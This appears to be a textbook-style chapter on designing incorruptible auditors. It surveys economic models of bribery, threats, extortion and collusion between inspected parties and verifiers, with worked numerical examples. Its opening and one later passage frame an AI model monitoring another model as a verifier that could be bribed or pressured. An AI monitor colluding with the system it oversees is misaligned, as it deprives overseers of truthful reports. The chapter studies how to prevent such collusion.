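# Bribery and Threats Against Verifiers: Designing Auditors Who Cannot Be Bought

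## How a verifier can be bought or frightened

A verifier observes what someone else does and reports on it to a third party who cannot watch directly. Building inspectors do this for city governments, auditors for shareholders, and customs officers for the treasury. An AI model does it when a company assigns it to monitor another model's work. The obvious weak point is that whoever is being inspected may find it cheaper to corrupt the verifier than to obey the rule.

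Economists have studied the problem formally since Jean Tirole's work on hierarchies in the 1980s, usually as a game with three players. The *principal* wants the truth and sets the rules and payments. The *agent* gains from breaking a rule if nobody reports it. The *verifier*, also called an auditor, monitor, supervisor or inspector, observes the agent and reports to the principal.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a full-scale example from the Indian state of Gujarat. The principal was the state's Pollution Control Board, which regulated about 20,000 plants. The agent was an industrial plant. The verifier was a private audit firm, which visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution and sent a report to the plant and the Board. A bad report could bring the plant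 a fine or closure, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports risked losing its certification. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), well below the cost of taking the readings. In a market like that, the prospect of next year's contract influences the auditor as a bribe would, even if no illicit payment is made.

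### Who moves when, and who sees what

*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) reduces the situation to a short sequence of moves. One example involves an investigator from the environmental protection agency and a plant that can dump hazardous waste instead of paying to treat it.

1. The principal sets the verifier's wage.
2. The agent decides whether to commit the violation. The verifier sees what the agent does and the principal does not.
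3. The agent and the verifier may strike a deal. In the simplest version the agent names a sum and the verifier takes it or leaves it.
4. The verifier reports a violation or reports nothing. A report of a violation starts a legal process that costs a guilty agent a known amount.
5. With some probability the principal later learns that the report was false, perhaps from a recheck, a tip, a discrepancy in the accounts or a contaminated river. The principal then dismisses the verifier, who loses the wage.

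If fraud is discovered at the last step, only the verifier suffers, because Ortner and Chassang assume that the evidence against the agent is gone by then. A plant that dumped its waste and bought a clean report therefore keeps its gain. This assumption is unfavorable to the principal, sometimes unrealistically so, since a regulator who finds a poisoned well may be able to build a new case. It fits well enough when the only good sample is gone.

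In the full version of the model, only the agent knows how much the violation is worth, and only the verifier knows how much he or she dislikes lying.

### Bribes, threats and extortion

A *bribe* is a payment from the agent to the verifier for a false or missing report. For example, a plant owner might pay an emissions auditor to write down a reading just under the limit. The most the agent will pay is the *stake*, which is what it loses if the verifier files a true report. If the plant faces a fine of a million rupees and no other penalty, the stake is a million rupees. A *side contract* is the hidden agreement about what the verifier will report and who pays whom. It can be a simple cash deal or an understanding that lenient readings bring the auditor repeat business.

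A *threat* is harm that the agent promises the verifier if the verifier reports truthfully. A builder might tell an inspector that a failed inspection will end in a lawsuit against the inspector personally. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) traces the distinction between bribes and threats to Jeremy Bentham, who contrasted "alluring" inducements with "painfully operating" ones. The title means "silver or lead?", a message that drug cartels often sent to Colombian judges in their first week in office. The paper also counts smear campaigns and legal harassment as threats, and officials in peaceful countries complain of both. These complaints suggest that bribes are not the only tool used on officials, since an official can turn down a bribe and be no worse off, and so would have little reason to complain of pressure.

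An agent can switch between bribing a verifier and threatening one. *Plata y Plomo*, a study of Italian municipal governments published in February 2026, found that higher pay for cabinet members led to more criminal attacks on them. The American Economic Association's summary of the study describes a shift from bribery to violence. Paying verifiers enough to resist bribes may therefore put them in more danger.

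In *extortion*, the verifier demands money from an agent who has done nothing wrong and threatens a damaging report if the agent refuses. For example, an inspector tells a builder whose wiring is sound that it will fail unless the builder pays. From outside this can look like bribery, because the agent pays the verifier in both cases, and legal scholars have debated whether the test should be who made the first approach. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008), in *Bribery vs. extortion*, instead ask whether the false report helps or hurts the agent. That test is better for designing rules, since a builder who offers money first may simply know that inspectors in that town fail builders who don't. If the builder refuses to pay and the inspector files the false report, Khalil and colleagues call it framing.

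### Hard evidence and soft reports

How far a verifier can do any of this depends on what can go into the report. *Hard evidence* is evidence that a verifier can hide but not forge. A *soft report* is a statement that the verifier can make whether or not it is true. In the emissions case, a sealed sample with a laboratory's certificate is close to hard evidence, while a number pencilled on a form is a soft report.

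Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, formalize the difference. Their verifier finds good news about the agent, bad news or no news. If the evidence is hard, a verifier with bad news can only report it or claim to have found nothing. If the evidence is soft, the verifier can send any of the three reports, regardless of what he or she found.

Khalil and colleagues take their cases from traffic policing. An officer can ignore a drunk driver's blood sample but cannot create a tainted one for a sober driver. Whether a car ran a red light, though, may depend on the officer's word. They also account for forging being easier with help, which most earlier models left out. The officer and the drunk driver together can easily substitute a clean sample, so evidence that is hard for the officer alone is soft for the pair. Evidence in Ortner and Chassang's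 model is between hard and soft, because the verifier can always send either report but the principal catches a false one some of the time.

### The price of a false report

Write *w* for the verifier's wage and *q* for the *detection probability*, the chance that the principal later discovers a false report. An honest verifier ends up with *w*. A verifier who accepts a bribe *b* and files a false report keeps the bribe for certain and keeps the wage with probability 1 − *q*. Taking the bribe pays when

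*b* + (1 − *q*)*w* > *w*, which simplifies to *b* > *qw*.

An auditor who earns a wage *w* of 50 and faces a one-in-five chance *q* of discovery turns down a bribe of 10 but accepts one of 11. Only the product of *q* and *w* matters here, so doubling the chance of discovery protects the report just as well as doubling the wage does.

The condition depends on *limited liability*, which means the principal can withhold a verifier's promised pay but cannot fine the verifier beyond that. A town can fire an inspector who passed a dangerous staircase and stop the salary, but it cannot also demand ten years' pay from the inspector. If it could add a fine *F*, a bribe would have to exceed *q*(*w* + *F*), and a large enough fine would make up for weak detection without a higher wage. The condition also assumes that the verifier is risk-neutral (a sure 10 is as good as an even chance of 20) and has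 no conscience. Ortner and Chassang model conscience as a private cost of lying, η, so the bribe has to exceed *qw* + η.

Threats reduce the bribe an agent must offer. Suppose the verifier expects harm worth *h* to follow a truthful report. Honesty then yields only *w* − *h*, and the verifier does better by lying whenever *b* + *h* > *qw*. If *h* alone exceeds *qw*, the agent need not offer any money.

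Suppose a plant gains 40 by dumping its waste and loses 100 if the verifier reports it, and the principal discovers a false report with probability 0.2. With an honest verifier, dumping leaves the plant 60 worse off. With a corrupt one, the plant keeps 40 minus the bribe. The gain of 40 is the temptation to dump, but once the waste is in the river, the owner will pay at most the stake of 100 to avoid a report.

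An owner who negotiates *before* dumping can still walk away and comply, so he would pay no more than 40. Ortner and Chassang assume that bargaining happens after the violation, which they think is reasonable for short encounters such as visits by rotating inspectors. They find bargaining beforehand more plausible when the same people deal with each other repeatedly. The example leaves out the verifier's wage, which the principal has to choose.

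### What a side contract needs

In the example, any bribe between 0.2*w* and 100 leaves both the plant owner and the verifier better off once the waste is gone. To produce a false report, they must still agree on a price, move the money and enforce the promise. Remedies for corruption disrupt at least one of these steps.

Agreeing on a price is harder when the owner doesn't know what the verifier will accept. If the owner knows that the verifier earns 50 and that *q* is 0.2, an offer slightly above 10 is enough, but an owner who has to guess may offer too little and end up in court. The principal can raise the verifier's minimum price above the most the owner would pay, or try to keep that minimum secret.

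The bribe then has to be paid in secret, and some of its value is lost. Angelucci and Russo model this by assuming that the verifier receives less than a dollar for each dollar the agent sends. If a quarter is lost to middlemen or to gifts that the verifier would never have bought, the plant's 100 is worth 75 to the verifier. They also assume that agents have no wealth of their own, so they can't pass on more than the principal pays them. That may suit an employee who falsifies a time sheet with a supervisor, but it fits a chemical plant poorly, because the plant has money of its own.

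Finally, no court will enforce a bribe. If the owner pays first, the auditor can keep the money and report the dumping anyway. If the auditor files a clean report first, the owner can refuse to pay. According to Angelucci and Russo, such agreements depend on trust, repeated dealing or violence. Ortner and Chassang assume that both sides keep the deal, and they picture the verifier destroying the evidence in front of the agent, which makes the exchange something like a cash sale. This assumption makes bribery easier than it may be in practice. Itoh, an economist whom Angelucci and Russo quote, concedes that it is extreme but finds it equally extreme to suppose that nobody can honour any promise. It is the cautious assumption for a principal, though it may mean paying to prevent deals that would have failed anyway. A principal can also make the promise harder to rely on, for instance by rotating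 inspectors so that they never build trust with a site, or by giving one verifier a reason to betray another.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem shows what follows from its assumptions, not whether they hold. Ortner and Chassang's result, for example, assumes that verifiers cannot prove to an agent what their incentives are. In a laboratory the experimenter can fix the wage, the stake and the detection probability and see every bribe, which is rarely possible outside, but the sums are small and nobody's career or family is at risk. Field trials involve real plants and real money. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned half of 473 plants to new audit rules and compared auditors' readings with *back-checks*, second measurements that an independent agency took at the same places. The new rules combined assigned auditors, a fixed fee from a central pool, a 20 percent chance of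 a back-check on each reading and, in the second year, pay for accuracy. The experiment could not separate the effects of these parts, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. With AI agents, a researcher can run the same bargain thousands of times, change one sentence of the instructions between runs and read every message between briber and verifier. But it is harder to say what counts as a bribe for a system without a bank account, and a finding about one model may not hold for the next release.

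## What it costs to outbid a bribe

An old remedy for corruption is to pay officials enough that they have something to lose. *Corruption and Development* (Bardhan, 1997) gives examples going back centuries. Under the Ch'ing dynasty, China's district magistrates received an extra allowance called *yang-lien yin*, "money to nourish honesty". In 1765, Robert Clive reached a similar conclusion about the East India Company, whose officials had great power and meager salaries. Bardhan also credits high official pay with much success against corruption in modern Singapore and Hong Kong. But both cities also built strong anti-corruption agencies, so their record can't show what high pay achieved alone.

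The payment needed to outbid a bribe depends on how much the briber can afford, how often the principal discovers false reports, and whether the principal wants an honest verifier or only a law-abiding agent.

### The price with a fixed wage

The plant from the earlier example again has a gain of 40 from dumping, a stake of 100 and a detection probability of 0.2. Everyone knows the verifier's wage *w*, the verifier has no scruples about lying, and the owner chooses the size of the bribe.

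The verifier won't accept a bribe below 0.2*w*, where *w* is the wage. Once the waste is in the river, every bribe is unprofitable if that minimum reaches 100, which requires a wage of 100/0.2, or 500.

A principal who cares more about protecting the river than about keeping the verifier honest can pay a wage of just 200. The verifier would still lie for a bribe slightly above 40, but that would use up the owner's whole gain from dumping. The owner can work this out beforehand, and so complies without offering a bribe. Ortner and Chassang prove more generally that the lowest fixed wage that deters a violation is the agent's gain divided by the detection probability.

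If bribery were impossible, the cost would be zero. An unpaid verifier would have no reason to lie, so the owner would have no reason to dump. The entire 200 is therefore the cost of preventing a bribe. Ortner and Chassang treat the case without bribery as the short run, before agents learn that their inspectors will take money. A new inspection scheme could therefore look cheap in its first year and fail in its third. They also show that a principal can reduce the cost by varying wages and keeping them secret.

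Raising the fine doesn't help here. If the plant stood to lose 200 instead of 100, the wage needed to defeat every bribe would double to 1,000, while the wage needed to deter dumping would stay at 200. The owner expects to pay a bribe instead of the fine, and the size of that bribe depends on what the verifier has to lose.

The wage needed to deter dumping is lower if the verifier can bargain. A verifier who sets the bribe will demand the full 100, which makes dumping a bad idea even if the principal pays no wage. If chance decides who sets the bribe and the owner does so 80% of the time, a wage of 125 is enough to deter dumping. If each side is equally likely to set it, dumping loses money on average at any wage. The figure of 200 is therefore cautious, because it assumes the verifier has no bargaining power.

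Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, assume that the bribe is a fixed share of the fine. In their numerical example, the fine is $10,000 and the enforcer has enough bargaining power to get 70 percent of it, so an offender who is caught pays a $7,000 bribe. With an 11 percent chance of getting caught, an offender expects to lose $770 instead of $1,100. The risk that officers will extort money from innocent people reduces the deterrent further, to $539, because obeying the law no longer guarantees safety. In this model, a higher fine would restore some of the lost deterrence by raising the bribe, but the fine in the example already equals everything the offender owns.

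### Getting the premium back

A wage of 200 or 500 may be far more than a verifier could earn elsewhere. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, propose a way for the government to recover the excess. They study an official who works for two periods and may be offered a bribe in each. They solve the problem backward from the last period, when the official is hardest to deter because there is no future job to lose.

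A payment at the end of a career can also deter bribery in earlier years, since an official who loses the job early never collects it. Suppose the verifier in the example earns no more than other jobs pay, can take a bribe of 100 every year, and has a one-in-five chance of being caught promptly each time. A pension of 500, forfeited on dismissal, is enough to make the bribe unattractive every year. Ignoring interest, the principal pays the 500 once instead of every year.

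The pension makes the job more attractive than other work, so applicants should be willing to pay to get it. Becker and Stigler have the government charge applicants an entrance fee that covers the premium. A forfeitable bond does much the same thing. The verifier deposits money when taking the job and gets it back only if they leave with a clean record. With a wage of 50, a bond of 450 brings the amount at risk to 500.

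In theory, then, a bond can keep inspectors honest at almost no cost to the principal, but a building inspector who earns 50 is unlikely to have 450 to deposit. This is the limited liability problem again, since a verifier too poor to pay a fine is also too poor to post a bond. The bond also gives the principal a reason to accuse honest inspectors and keep their deposits, so the scheme needs a court or arbitrator that both sides trust.

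### Paying for evidence

Becker and Stigler's other proposal was to let enforcers join victims in claiming compensation. An enforcer who lets an offender go then gives up a share of the money.

At the plant, the same idea would mean rewarding the verifier for proof of dumping. If the verifier gets 100 for handing in a contaminated sample, the owner cannot profitably offer more to suppress it. A reward of 40 is enough to deter dumping, because matching it with a bribe would use up the owner's gain. If nobody dumps, the principal never pays the reward, whereas a wage premium is paid to every verifier every year, whether or not anyone broke the rules.

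This works if the sample is hard evidence. A verifier who could invent the dumping would accuse everyone to collect a large reward. Ortner and Chassang point out that this risk limits how far rewards can replace wages when the principal catches only some false reports. In the running example, the cheapest combination that keeps the verifier honest about innocent plants is a wage of about 89, less than half of 200, plus about 22 for a report of dumping. The verifier loses both if the report proves false. Polinsky and Shavell warn that high rewards also give enforcers more reason to frame or extort innocent people.

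So far the verifier has seen the violation without having to look for it. In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) study a pollution inspector who does have to look, and whose effort the regulator cannot observe. In the model, as Bardhan describes it, the regulator sets a commission for the inspector on the fines the factory pays, a penalty for an inspector who hides pollution, and a penalty for a factory that pays a bribe. The factory then decides how much to pollute while the inspector decides how hard to look. If the inspector finds pollution, the two can bargain over a bribe, which the regulator may later discover.

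Mookherjee and Png find that raising the penalty for corruption can increase pollution. An inspector who hopes for bribes has a reason to search hard for violations. A higher penalty that is still too small to stop the bribes makes them less valuable to the inspector, who then searches less, and the factory pollutes more.

Mookherjee and Png conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors, and that society should wipe it out rather than tolerate it as a kind of commission that the factory pays. In their model, this means making an honest report more profitable to the inspector than a bribe. But Polinsky and Shavell note that this conclusion relies on fines having no upper limit. If the law caps fines, or the factory is nearly bankrupt, the regulator may be unable to eliminate bribery at a reasonable cost.

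### Tirole's supervisor

A promised reward costs nothing only if the event that triggers it never happens. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole considers a supervisor who looks for evidence of something the agent did not choose, such as how easy the job is. The supervisor will sometimes find that evidence however the agent behaves, and the principal must then pay the reward.

1. A city hires a contractor to build a road. The work costs 100 on hard ground and 70 on easy ground. The contractor knows which it is and the city does not.
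2. The city offers a fixed price of 100, because a contractor on hard ground would refuse anything less. On easy ground the contractor makes an extra 30.
3. The city sends an inspector, who sometimes finds proof that the ground is easy and otherwise finds nothing. The inspector can hide the proof but cannot forge it. If the city sees it, the price falls to 70.
4. The contractor therefore has a stake of 30 in keeping the proof hidden, and will pay the inspector up to that much. An inspector who hides it runs little risk, since honest inspectors often find nothing too.
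5. To outbid the contractor, the city has to promise the inspector 30 for proof.

The reward has to match the contractor's stake of 30 because the contractor could outbid anything less. If the city offered the inspector 20, the contractor could offer 25, and the contractor and inspector would both gain. But with a reward of 30, the city saves nothing when the proof arrives, because it gives the inspector the 30 it takes from the contractor.

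The city can recover some of this through a lower salary. An inspector who finds proof on one job in five expects to average 6 per job in rewards and might accept a salary 6 lower per job. But most people prefer a steady income, so the inspector will want something extra for the uncertainty, and the salary can't go below zero. Che, Huang and Zhang (2021), in *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy*, list among Tirole's central findings that a corruptible supervisor is still useful to the principal. Tirole also argued that the supervisor becomes less useful as the information becomes harder to verify.

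The city can also lower the reward needed to keep the inspector honest by reducing what the contractor gains from hiding the proof. Instead of paying a fixed price, it could reimburse the contractor's costs and let the contractor keep half of any saving below 100. On easy ground the contractor would then make 15 instead of 30. The contractor would pay at most 15 to hide the proof, so a reward of 15 is enough.

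But the contractor now also keeps only half of what it saves by working carefully, so it has less reason to be careful. The city gives up some of the contractor's effort to save money on the inspector. The same tradeoff exists in an office where a manager's evaluation decides who gets a bonus. In the collusion-proof contract that Che and colleagues derive, a supervisor who reports that a worker shirked receives the pay that the worker loses. The bigger the bonus, the more the company has to pay for an honest bad review, so an employer who does not trust its managers may do better with smaller bonuses.

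### The collusion-proofness principle

Under Tirole's contract, the inspector and the contractor have nothing to gain from a side contract. According to the *collusion-proofness principle*, any contract that leads to bribery can be replaced by one that prevents it and leaves the principal at least as well off, so the principal loses nothing by considering only contracts of this kind.

The argument works by turning the bribe into an official payment. Suppose that under some contract the contractor gets the full 100 for easy ground and pays the inspector 20 to hide the proof. The contractor keeps 10 after costs. The city could instead promise 20 to an inspector who hands in the proof and pay 80 to the contractor, who again keeps 10. Both parties end up where the bribe would have left them, so neither has a reason to make a secret deal. The city still spends 100 in total, but it now knows what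 kind of ground it has and may be able to use that to find a cheaper contract.

The argument depends on three assumptions. The city must be able to tie payments to every possible report, including paying a contractor whose job has just been shown to be easy. It must know enough about the inspector to calculate what bribe would have changed hands. It must also keep its promises after the proof arrives, when it would rather not pay. A public body may be unable to meet any of these conditions, since laws set its pay scales and voters would object to what looks like a payoff.

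The principle also concerns what an ideal contract can achieve for the principal. It does not imply that a regulator with an ordinary budget should eliminate bribery at any cost.

### When to put up with some bribery

A principal might tolerate bribery because many verifiers are honest anyway. A principal who cannot tell which ones are honest has to pay the premium to all of them, including those who would never have taken a bribe. Che and colleagues report that Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) found that allowing collusion is cheaper when the share of honest auditors is large.

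The running example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the principal pays no wage premium and the owner cannot tell which inspectors are corrupt. Dumping gains the owner 40 if the inspector takes a trivial bribe and loses 60 if the inspector is honest. If half of all inspectors are corrupt, dumping loses the owner 10 on average. It becomes profitable only when more than six inspectors in ten are corrupt. Below that share, raising every inspector's wage to 200 would not make this plant more compliant.

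Plants also differ in how much they gain from a violation. If nine plants gain 40 from dumping and a tenth gains 90, a wage of 200 deters the nine and leaves the tenth to dump and pay a bribe. Deterring the tenth takes a wage of 450. The principal doesn't know in advance which plant is the exception, so if each plant has its own verifier, it has to raise all ten wages and spend another 2,500 to prevent one violation. That may be worth it for a plant that could poison a reservoir, but not for one that makes too much noise at night.

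Besley and McLaren (1993), in *Taxes and Bribery*, apply similar reasoning to tax inspectors, some honest and some not. A government can pay its inspectors what they could earn elsewhere, an *efficiency wage* high enough to deter bribery, or a *capitulation wage* so low that only people who plan to take bribes apply. They show that any of the three can bring in the most revenue after costs, depending on the circumstances.

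For example, suppose an honest inspector collects 300 in taxes, a corrupt one collects 60, and either could earn 100 elsewhere. If half the applicants are honest, a wage of 100 yields a net 80 per inspector, and an efficiency wage does better only if it is below 220. If only one applicant in ten is honest, a wage of 100 loses 16 per inspector. A capitulation wage of 10 yields a net 50, so it beats any efficiency wage above 250. This comparison counts only the treasury's money, so it would be a poor guide for a fire inspectorate, where a false report can lead to a burned building.

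Che and colleagues give a different reason for leniency: supervisors make mistakes. They model a supervisor who evaluates two workers and either judges them accurately or picks one of four possible findings at random. If the supervisor picks at random 40 percent of the time, 30 percent of the findings are wrong. A contract that rewards the supervisor for every bad review will then punish some people who worked hard, which gives everyone less reason to work. Letting workers pay to correct certain findings can help.

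They find that this is the best policy only when supervisors are moderately accurate. If supervisors are very accurate, the principal should prevent collusion, and if they are very inaccurate, it should ignore their reports and pay for output alone. The advantage also disappears if there is only one worker, as in the plant example. Che and colleagues say that better supervision with a collusion-proof contract is still preferable where the principal can get it.

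### Where the price gets out of reach

The cost of a fixed wage rises quickly as detection gets worse. For the plant, the wages are:

| Chance of discovering a false report | Wage that deters dumping | Wage that defeats every bribe |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 500 |
| 5% | 800 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 4,000 | 10,000 |

At a 1 percent chance of discovery, the principal would have to pay the verifier a hundred times what the plant gains from dumping. It would do better to spend the money on rechecks or a second auditor. Outbidding a bribe also becomes expensive when the plant has a lot at stake. If a Gujarat auditor stood to lose only the $200 fee for a report, and the regulator discovered one false report in five, a bribe of just over $40 would be enough to save a plant from closure.

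A principal can spend less on wages by having each verifier cover several plants, so that the same wage is at risk in every report. Suppose a verifier inspects ten plants, each willing to pay a bribe of up to 100, and loses the whole wage if the principal discovers even one false report. If each false report has an independent 20 percent chance of being discovered, a verifier who sells all ten keeps the wage only about 11 percent of the time. A wage of about 1,120 is then enough to outbid the bribes, compared with a total of 5,000 for ten separate verifiers. The drawback is that one corrupt verifier compromises the reports on all ten plants.

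Friction in the side contract also lowers the wage needed to outbid a bribe. If a quarter of every bribe is lost before it reaches the verifier, the wage that deters dumping falls from 200 to 150.

These figures all assume the verifier has already seen the violation, but a plant owner can instead pay the verifier not to look. Polinsky and Shavell note that this protects the owner from an inspector who collects evidence, takes a bribe, and then demands more money. It is also harder to discover, because a recheck can expose a false reading, while an inspector who took no sample can claim to have looked and found nothing.

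Rewards for evidence have to be higher to prevent owners from paying verifiers not to inspect. Suppose a plant has dumped its waste, and an inspection costs the verifier 5 in time and trouble and finds proof half the time. If the reward for proof is 100, the verifier expects to earn 45 from inspecting, and the owner expects to lose 50. Both are better off if the owner pays the verifier between 45 and 50 not to inspect, even though the reward is large enough to stop the verifier from hiding proof after finding it.

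To close that gap, the principal must raise the reward to 110. The increase is the cost of the inspection divided by the chance that it produces proof, so it is small when inspections are cheap and usually produce proof. If an inspection at the same cost produces proof only one time in twenty, the reward must be 200.

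## Reports that can be forged, and verifiers who extort

Rewarding a verifier for reports of dumping is safe only if the verifier cannot fake them. Otherwise, the verifier may demand money from the owner of a clean plant in exchange for not filing a false report.

### How a reward can start extortion

Suppose the verifier earns a wage of 50 and the principal discovers one false report in five. The plant still gains 40 from dumping and loses 100 if the verifier reports it. The principal now adds a reward *R* for a report of dumping. A verifier caught in a lie loses both the wage and the reward.

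At a plant that dumped, a bribe must now cover both the lost reward and the 10 in wages that a lie puts at risk, so it must be at least *R* + 10.

At a clean plant, the verifier earns 50 for an honest report. A false accusation earns 0.8 × (50 + *R*) on average, which is more than 50 once *R* exceeds 12.5. Above that, the verifier can credibly threaten a clean plant and will want at least 0.8*R* − 10 to drop the threat. The table assumes that the owner pays only the minimum in both cases.

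| Reward | Bribe after dumping | Owner's result from dumping | Payment by a clean plant | Owner's result from complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 40 | 0 | 14 | −14 |
| 90 | None, the verifier reports | −60 | 62 | −62 |

With hard evidence, the last column would be zero in every row, and a reward of 30 would eliminate the gain from dumping. With forgeable reports, a reward of 90 ends bribery, but complying then costs the owner slightly more than dumping. At a wage of 50, no reward makes complying the better choice, so the principal has to raise the wage too. This is why the cheapest combination in the last section was a wage of 89 with a reward of only 22.

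Extortion also changes the effect of the verifier's bargaining power. When only guilty plants had to pay, a verifier who could demand the full 100 deterred dumping. If the verifier can also demand 100 from clean plants, the owner has no reason to comply, since the owner pays 100 either way and keeps the 40 by dumping.

### Why a principal might allow bribery but not extortion

Khalil and colleagues study this trade-off inside a firm, where an employer wants a worker to work hard. The example below follows their model, with numbers added for illustration.

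1. Hard work produces high output 30 percent of the time. Shirking never does.
2. After high output, the employer pays the worker 120. After low output, it sends a supervisor.
3. The supervisor finds proof of what the worker did 60 percent of the time and otherwise finds nothing.
4. Alone, the supervisor can hide proof but not forge it. With the worker's help, the supervisor can forge proof of hard work.

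An employer with an honest supervisor would pay the worker only for high output or proof of hard work. If the pay for proof is 100, a corrupt supervisor who finds none will help the worker forge it, and they'll share the 100.

The employer could prevent this by paying the supervisor 100 for admitting that they found nothing. But a supervisor with real proof of hard work would then want to hide it and collect the 100, or demand money from the worker for handing it in, so the reward meant to stop bribery would make extortion profitable. Paying the supervisor 100 for proof of hard work as well would make forgery attractive again.

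The employer can stop both by paying the *worker* 100 when the supervisor finds nothing, because nobody then gains from forging or hiding proof. But a shirker now gets 100 four times in ten. Khalil and colleagues find that a supervisor is worth using under this contract only if the chance of finding proof is higher than the chance that hard work produces high output. If it is lower, the employer does better to ignore the supervisor and pay for output alone.

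If the supervisor is worth using, the employer can usually do better still by tolerating some bribery. It officially pays the worker nothing when the supervisor finds nothing, knowing that the two will forge proof and split the 100. If they split it evenly, the worker's average pay changes like this:

| | Hard worker | Shirker | Gain from working hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 106 | 40 | 66 |
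| Bribery allowed | 92 | 20 | 72 |

The employer spends 106 on average either way. But the bribe costs a shirker more than a hard worker, because the supervisor finds no evidence about 40 percent of shirkers and only 28 percent of hard workers. This gives the worker more reason to work hard, so the employer can cut pay a little and still get the effort it wants.

Extortion has the opposite effect. If the supervisor can profitably threaten to hide proof of hard work, the worker ends up with the same amount whether or not the proof exists. The employer can then no longer use the proof to reward hard work, and is paying the supervisor as well. Khalil and colleagues show that the contract without corruption is always cheaper than one that allows this extortion.

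They explain the difference by saying that a bribe penalizes bad behavior while extortion penalizes good behavior. In the example this is only a matter of degree, since an unlucky hard worker also pays the bribe. The best contract still prevents some bribes by paying the supervisor the full 100 for reporting proof of shirking. This is safe because the supervisor can't forge that proof alone.

This is an exception to the collusion-proofness principle, which says that a principal can replace any bribe with an official payment. Here, the principal would replace the bribe by paying the worker and the supervisor 50 each when the supervisor finds nothing. But a supervisor with proof of hard work would then be tempted to hide it to collect the 50. The illicit payment doesn't create this temptation, because the pair can get it only by handing in proof.

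How much the employer gains depends on who sets the bribe. If the worker has all the bargaining power, the bribe is close to zero and the employer gains nothing by allowing it. If the supervisor has all the power, the worker loses the entire 100, and the risk of extortion costs the employer nothing extra.

Extortion also matters less when the worker has good alternatives. A cautious worker with other offers won't take a job in which hard work may go unpaid, so the employer has to raise the pay for an inspection that finds nothing. Once that matches the pay for proof of hard work, the supervisor can't extort the worker by threatening to report finding nothing. Khalil and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why extortion is a bigger problem in poor countries, though they don't test the idea.

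The rule that extortion is never worth allowing is specific to this model. As Khalil and colleagues acknowledge, Polinsky and Shavell find cases in which the best policy deters bribery but tolerates extortion, for instance when officers rarely have a chance to frame anyone. The government in Polinsky and Shavell's model has honest outside investigators, while the employer here has nobody else to ask.

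### Threatening to hide good news

A verifier can extort money without forging anything if the agent needs a favorable report. *A Theory of Abuse of Authority in Hierarchies* (Vafaï, 1999) studies a supervisor who has hard proof that an employee worked and threatens to report having seen nothing. Its main example is a manager who demands sexual favors in return for a promotion or raise.

Suppose the employee earns 100 if the supervisor proves that she worked and 60 if the supervisor reports nothing. She would pay the supervisor up to 40 to hand in the proof. Vafaï's remedy is to pay her 100 in both cases, so that hiding the proof no longer hurts her. The employer then pays the employee an extra 40 whenever the supervisor really has seen nothing. Vafaï calls this a paradox, because the possibility of blackmail benefits the victim.

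The remedy is needed only when supervision is poor. If the supervisor usually sees what the employee does, the risk of getting caught is enough to motivate her, and the best contract already pays the same for proof and for no finding.

The threat is the weak point of this model because the supervisor earns more for handing in proof than for reporting nothing, so he would lose money by carrying it out. Vafaï assumes that he would do it anyway, out of anger or to keep a reputation for vindictiveness, and cites Australian harassment cases in which supervisors did deny work to people who refused them. This assumption is plausible for a manager who will deal with the same staff for years. An inspector who visits a plant once has no reputation there to protect, so the owner could call his bluff. In Khalil and colleagues' model, the supervisor would make money by carrying out the threat, so the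 model doesn't have to assume he acts out of anger.

### When the report is only an opinion

Some reports have no evidence behind them. A procurement officer may have a fair idea of what a job should cost but no way to prove it. If the officer and the contractor agree on a story, the principal cannot check it, so asking the officer may seem pointless.

*Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows that the officer's opinion is still useful if the contractor knows more than the officer does. In the model, the contractor's cost is either high or low, and only the contractor knows which. The officer and the contractor both see the same imperfect signal of the cost. The officer then offers the contractor a secret deal about what they will both tell the principal.

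An officer who knew the contractor's cost exactly could pay the contractor just enough to join in whichever lie was most profitable. The two would act as a single firm, and the principal would learn no more than by asking the contractor alone. If the officer is unsure of the cost, terms that suit a high-cost contractor leave a low-cost one with a large profit at the officer's expense. This makes some lies not worth arranging, and the principal can design payments that take advantage of it.

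*Collusion and delegation under information control* (Asseyer, 2020) gives an example, here with the numbers scaled up. A city values a project at 270. The contractor's cost is 100, 200 or 300, each equally likely. Without an officer, the city's best offer is 100, which the contractor accepts only if its cost is 100, for an average gain of about 57. An officer who knew the exact cost and colluded with the contractor could not improve on this.

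Now suppose the officer can recognize a cost of 200 but can't tell 100 from 300. The city lets the officer choose the price. If the contractor accepts, the city pays 200 in total and the officer keeps whatever the contractor doesn't get. If the contractor refuses, the officer pays the city 100.

- An officer who knows that the cost is 200 offers 200 and breaks even.
- An officer who thinks the cost is 100 or 300 offers 100. Half the time the contractor accepts and the officer earns 100, and half the time the contractor refuses and the officer loses 100.

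The city's average gain rises to 80, the full gain available from the project. A bribe can't undermine the arrangement, because the officer pays for any increase in the contractor's price.

The city in this example does better when the officer knows less. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where the principal gains nothing from a useless signal or a perfect one and does best with one in between. Asseyer suggests that a procurement agency could limit what its officers know by showing them a project's details but not the contractor's past performance.

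The arrangement requires an officer who can afford to lose 100 and doesn't mind the gamble. Asseyer finds that an officer who can't absorb any loss is no help to the principal, so limited liability is a problem here too. In Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' model, a risk-neutral officer is as useful to the principal as seeing the signal directly. The more the officer dislikes risk, the more the principal has to pay the officer to bear it, and in the extreme case the officer's opinion becomes worthless.

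### Delegating to the verifier

In Asseyer's example, the city deals only with the officer, who then deals with the contractor. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues prove that, in their model, delegating this way can match the best contract in which the principal deals with both. They call this the Equivalence Principle.

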